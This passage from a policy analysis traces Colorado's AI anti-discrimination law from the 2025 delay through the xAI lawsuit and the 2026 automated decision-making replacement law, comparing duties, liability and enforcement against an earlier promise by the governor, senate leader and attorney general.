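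Rodriguez was describing his opponents, but the industry also treated liability as the central issue in its own statements. This matters for judging the promise because the letter's signers had offered businesses fewer duties in advance in return for answering for harm afterwards. In August the industry got much of what it wanted on disclosure but objected to the terms on which developers would answer for harm. It accepted some liability, since it supported HB25B-1008, which would have let people bring discrimination complaints against developers. But it would not accept a rule that made a developer pay for a customer's violation.

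### Two bills shrink to one delay

The House Appropriations Committee amended HB25B-1008 on 22 August so that it no longer repealed anything. The revised text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning implementing consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, kept every duty in the 2024 act and moved the start date to 1 October 2026. The House gave the bill preliminary approval on Sunday without debate, in case the talks on the other bill failed.

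They failed the next day. Rodriguez saw no way to pass his rewrite in the Senate, so he replaced the whole text of SB25B-004 with the 2024 act's own provisions, changing the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. He could not have set a later date without changing the bill's title, which described measures "effective no later than June 30, 2026, to increase transparency". The title stayed the same, although the bill now only postponed the act's transparency requirements.

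Senators adopted the new text 34 to 0 and passed the bill 32 to 2. According to The Colorado Sun, Rodriguez told them that a solution acceptable to all sides had become "impossible".

Titone took her name off the bill in protest. She thought the coalition had reached a good policy and that technology companies "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make". She had also fought a delay in May, and she urged House members to vote against this one. Representative Sheila Lieder, another Democrat, asked whether people were really free when private companies held so much power over who got a job, health care or a loan.

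Michael Carter, the House Democrat who had sponsored HB25B-1008 with Lindstedt, wanted the delay so that legislators could "do it right". School boards and school executives welcomed it too, because they could not afford to comply by February.

The House passed SB25B-004 by 48 to 14 on Tuesday 26 August, with Democrats casting all but two of the votes against it, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The Senate approved the final version by 29 to 3. The Colorado House of Representatives' *House Calendar* (2025) for 26 August still listed HB25B-1008, but the session ended without a final vote on it. Polis signed the delay on 28 August, according to Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

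The letter's signers had kept open the option of a delay, but the delay made none of the changes they had promised. All eight disclosure duties remained in the statute, with the same definitions, treatment of small deployers and provision for appeals to the deployer. The state was no closer than in June 2024 to relying mainly on after-the-fact enforcement. Simon argues that this was no victory for the industry, because the act it would face in June was the same one it would have faced in February. He is right that the text did not change, but businesses gained five months without the duties and another chance to remove them.

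All three signers could still claim to be working on a revision, but they wanted different ones. Polis had called the session, citing the letter, and got the extra time he had asked for but not a simpler law. Rodriguez had written a replacement and repeatedly compromised on it, but he still defended disclosure to consumers and had added a liability rule that the letter did not mention. Weiser had no vote and played a less visible part. The Colorado Sun counted him and Polis among the critics who now hoped for changes in 2026.

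The new date at least gave them a full 120-day session to make those changes. The session would end in May, about seven weeks before the duties began.

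## The 2026 replacement law measured against the promise

In 2026 the two sides did much of their bargaining before anyone introduced a bill. Polis set up a working group and released its draft in March. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the draft dropped bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risks, and concentrated on transparency notices. Polis was now proposing a law that relied on disclosure, although he had promised in the letter to move away from it.

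The draft also proposed a way to settle the liability dispute that had ended the August talks. A developer would be liable for discriminatory results if its customer used the tool as designed, and the customer would be liable if it modified the tool or used it in a way the developer had not intended. The governor's office said industry and consumer advocates broadly supported this, although legislators were still negotiating the details at the end of April.

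### The xAI lawsuit and the court order

On 9 April, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the 2024 act. It argued that the rules on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' output to fit the state's views, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The company relied on the First Amendment, due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. Two weeks later, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. This was the federal government's first move against a state AI law under an executive order President Trump issued in December 2025.

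Weiser, the defendant, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case. StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026) quotes their motion, in which Weiser committed not to write rules until the legislative session ended. He also said he did not intend to enforce the 2024 act, or any law replacing it, until he had finished the rules. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the delay would leave people exposed to "real and documented harms".

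On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause on terms that went further than Weiser's undertaking. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from investigating or suing over violations of the 2024 act or its replacement that occur before a cut-off date. That date is 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI has until 28 days after final rules are adopted to make. The rules are due by 1 January 2027, so the bar could last well into that year unless the court changes it.

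The working group had finished its draft weeks before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit did not start the search for a compromise, but it may have made legislators more eager to finish.

### Passage and start date

Rodriguez and the Senate President, James Coleman, introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, less than two weeks before the session ended. No witness had supported Rodriguez's revision bill at its 2025 hearing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records broader support for the new bill by 5 May 2026. The Colorado Technology Association, which had opposed the earlier bill, testified in support, as did the ACLU of Colorado, the teachers' union and the state's hospitals. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Reports were among those asking for amendments, but nobody testified against the bill.

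The Senate passed the replacement bill 34 to 1 on 7 May and the House passed it 57 to 6 on 9 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The co-sponsors included Titone, who had fought both attempts to delay the 2024 act in 2025, and Baisley, who had tried to repeal its requirements altogether.

The signers' allies therefore met the letter's deadline almost seven weeks before the old duties were due to begin on 30 June. However, the final section of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) delays all of the act until 1 January 2027, except for a few provisions, mostly on rulemaking. The delay seems to include the repeal of the old text, so on a literal reading the 2024 duties were law for the second half of 2026. This made little practical difference, because only Weiser could enforce them and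 the court had barred him from doing so.

### What legislators dropped and what they kept

The new act concerns automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data to produce output used in decisions about individuals. The act keeps three of the eight proactive disclosure duties.

| Duty in the 2024 act | Under the 2026 act |
|---|---|
| Developer's documentation for deployers and other developers | Kept for deployers, in shorter form; developers must also notify deployers of material updates |
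| Developer's public statement | Removed |
| Developer's report of discrimination risks to the Attorney General, deployers and other developers | Removed |
| Deployer's notice to the consumer before a decision | Kept, but shorter; a prominent posting or link is enough |
| Deployer's explanation of an adverse decision | Kept; due within 30 days, with further details on request |
| Deployer's public statement | Removed |
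| Deployer's report of discrimination to the Attorney General | Removed |
| Notice that a consumer is dealing with an AI | Removed, but a separate 2026 law on chatbots has a similar duty |

Developers must still tell deployers what a tool is for, which uses are known to be harmful, what categories of data it was trained on and what its known limitations are. They must also explain how to monitor it and how a human should review its output. These duties apply only to tools they market, configure or contract out for consequential decisions.

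The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that, from 1 January 2027, the chatbot law will require chatbot operators to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and to send the Attorney General an annual report. Legislators created this reporting requirement in the same month that they ended the state's requirement to report discrimination. The chatbot law deals mainly with children's safety and self-harm, so it is not a failure to revise the 2024 act, but businesses must still give the state information about AI without being asked.

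Legislators cut most heavily where the letter had promised nothing specific. They repealed the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programs, impact assessments and annual checks for discrimination, which removed much of what xAI had sued over. They kept three disclosures and the rights that depend on them, which the labour and consumer coalition had most wanted to keep. After an adverse outcome, a consumer can still correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review.

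The 2026 law defines human review more closely than the 2024 act did. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not simply defer to the tool. But a deployer must provide a review only where it is "commercially reasonable", whereas the 2024 act required one wherever it was technically feasible. Consumers also have no right to correct opinions, predictions or scores.

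The 2026 law partly fulfills the promise to remove the act's proactive duties. It removes five of the eight, including both reports to the Attorney General. Deployers must still give notice before every covered decision and explain every adverse one, even if no one has complained.

### Enforcement and liability

The Attorney General alone can enforce these duties, and a violation is a deceptive trade practice, as it was under the 2024 act. The cure period is new. If the Attorney General thinks a business can fix a violation, he must send it a notice, and he can sue only if the business has not fixed the problem within 60 days. He can skip this step if the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The cure period expires on 1 January 2030. From January 2028 the Attorney General must tell legislators each year how many cases he has filed and how many cure periods he has offered.

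Because the act no longer includes a duty of reasonable care, the Attorney General can use it against a missing notice but not against discrimination itself. Discrimination cases now depend on older laws such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. Legislators created no new private right of action, but they kept existing rights to sue and set rules for dividing fault in discrimination cases.

A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, advertised or contracted for, and that the tool materially influenced the decision. The court then divides fault between them according to each one's share in the violation. Legislators added no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows, so the industry avoided the clause it had rejected in August 2025. In return, neither a developer nor a deployer can use a contract to make the other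 pay for its own discrimination. This especially protects small deployers, which would have little power to refuse such a clause from a large software company.

This is a form of after-the-fact enforcement, because a business no longer has to show in advance that it is guarding against discrimination but must answer for discrimination once someone brings a case. But rejected applicants or other agencies may bring these cases, as well as the Attorney General, who was central to the letter's plan. Under the act, he will mostly check whether businesses have sent notices, kept records and offered reviews. That falls short of the second test, which says businesses should answer mostly for harm rather than for meeting a list of requirements.

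The budget does not suggest a large enforcement effort either. For the 2026–27 financial year, legislators gave the Attorney General's Department of Law $46,190 for the act, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. That figure may understate what the office will do, because the duties apply for only half of that year and the office can use other staff from a workforce that The Colorado Sun puts at more than 650.

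### One rejected job applicant

Suppose a Colorado employer uses a tool that ranks résumés, and on 1 February 2027 it rejects an applicant because the tool ranked her low. The employer should already have told her that it uses such a tool. A clear link on the application page would be enough.

The employer then has 30 days, until 3 March, to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. It must also tell her how to exercise her rights and how to find out the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data the tool used. If the tool had misread her employment dates, she could have them corrected and ask for a person to reconsider her application.

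Suppose the employer sends nothing. She complains, and on 1 April the employer receives a notice of violation from the Attorney General. It has until 31 May to cure the violation, presumably by sending the explanation, though it may have filled the job long before then. If it cures the violation in time, the Attorney General cannot sue over it unless he can show that the employer acted knowingly or had done this repeatedly.

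The employer could still face a discrimination claim after curing the violation. If the applicant believed the tool marked down older people, she could bring a claim under existing discrimination law, and the developer could share the fault if the employer had used the tool as advertised.

Under the 2024 act, an employer too large for the small-deployer exemption would have had to assess the tool before the job candidate applied and report any discrimination the employer found. It would have had no cure period.

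Under the 2026 act, an employer that doesn't tell a rejected applicant about the AI tool it used breaks the law even if the rejection was fair. If enforcement began only with a complaint, the employer would not have had to tell her about the tool.

The dates in this example assume that the federal court order no longer applies. If Weiser adopts the rules at the end of December, xAI will have until late January to file its request, and the court may well not have ruled by 3 March. The order would then protect the employer from both an investigation and a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

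### Definition, small companies and appeals

The letter's signers wanted to narrow the definition of AI. Taken alone, the law's definition of ADMT is broader than the ordinary idea of AI, because it includes any computation on personal data that helps make a decision about a person. Legislators instead narrowed the law through a second threshold and exclusions for calculators, ordinary spreadsheets, fraud prevention, advertising and routine scheduling, among other things. They also dropped legal services from the list of consequential decisions and exempted most health-care businesses except when they hire.

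The new law covers a tool only if it "materially influence[s]" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The 2024 act required only that the output assist in the decision and be able to alter it. The new law therefore covers fewer uses, as the signers promised, but they had also promised to follow other states with large technology sectors. California's rules, which take effect on the same day, cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two regimes in *A view from DC* and calls Colorado's approach broader.

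The duties apply to businesses of every size, so small deployers have lost their special exemption. They are still better off on balance, because the law no longer requires anyone to do the paperwork that the exemption had spared them. A lender or landlord that buys its software still has to do more for consumers than the developer does, because it must give the notices and arrange the reviews. The letter's aim of putting the burden on developers is reflected mainly in the liability rules.

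Under the 2026 law, a rejected consumer still appeals to the deployer. The letter had proposed appeals to the Attorney General, but legislators did not adopt that change.

### Weiser's rules

The act requires the Attorney General to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. On 11 August 2026, Weiser's office published a first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. The draft would require considerably more disclosure than the act itself does.

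The act requires a deployer to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The August draft would also require the deployer to give the principal reasons, as the 2024 act did, and not simply cite its "internal standards". If a score was among the reasons, the deployer would have to reveal the score and the data behind it. On request, it would have to name each source of its data. A deployer that could not explain how the tool influenced the decision would be breaking the law, which could rule out some opaque tools.

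In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses a tool to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview and must notify the other 77. This employer can add the required information to notices it already sends under federal credit-reporting law. Others would need to send a separate explanation.

Weiser's August draft is hard to reconcile with his promise, since he had signed a letter against proactive disclosure. The legislature did tell him to write rules that gave consumers "meaningful and understandable information", but he had discretion over how much detail to require and chose to require a lot.

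His office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed some of the revisions but argued that the draft still went beyond the act. Deployers would still have to name their data sources, although the act mentions only "types, categories, and sources". This objection is weaker than it looks because naming a source is an ordinary way to disclose it.

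Crenshaw's complaint about material influence is stronger. The October draft presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output about the person and the outcome was consistent with that output. The presumption would cover a recruiter who read the whole résumé and independently reached the same view as the tool, although the employer could rebut it with evidence of that review. But without such a presumption, an employer could avoid the act by having someone approve every ranking.

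In a cover letter to the October draft, Weiser's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while businesses adapted. That statement is closer to the 2024 promise than anything in the rules. Crenshaw objected that it does not bind future enforcement decisions or define those violations, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the new obligations. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups also complained about the short time to prepare.

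Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. In joint comments, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposals a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Kara Williams of EPIC repeated that concern at the hearing.

Weiser does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December. Crenshaw had expected them only shortly before the new year.

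### A new attorney general

Weiser will have little time to enforce whatever he adopts. Term limits kept him from running again, and Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, was projected to win the November race to succeed him (KOAA News 5, *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General*, 2026). She takes office on 12 January 2027, eleven days after the duties begin.

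She has given little sign of how she will enforce the act. When The Colorado Sun asked her in June whether the new law struck the right balance, she said she expected "repeated conversations" about AI and wanted to make sure nobody used it unlawfully. She then turned to the cost of data centres. In the same interview she promised to take on companies that misuse personal data, which could lead her to some of the same businesses. She did not mention notices, cure periods or Weiser's stated focus.

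Her appointments do not suggest a single approach. On 3 December, her campaign's *Attorney General-Elect Jena Griswold Announces Top Hires and Transition Team* named Kara Veitch, the governor's chief legal counsel from 2021 to 2026, as chief deputy. One co-chair of her transition team is David Seligman, a workers' rights lawyer who ran against her in the primary. He had told The Colorado Sun that he preferred the deal of August 2025, with less red tape for small businesses and more liability for the most powerful companies. Griswold could drop Weiser's enforcement policy on her first day, but the federal court order would ordinarily bind her as his successor.
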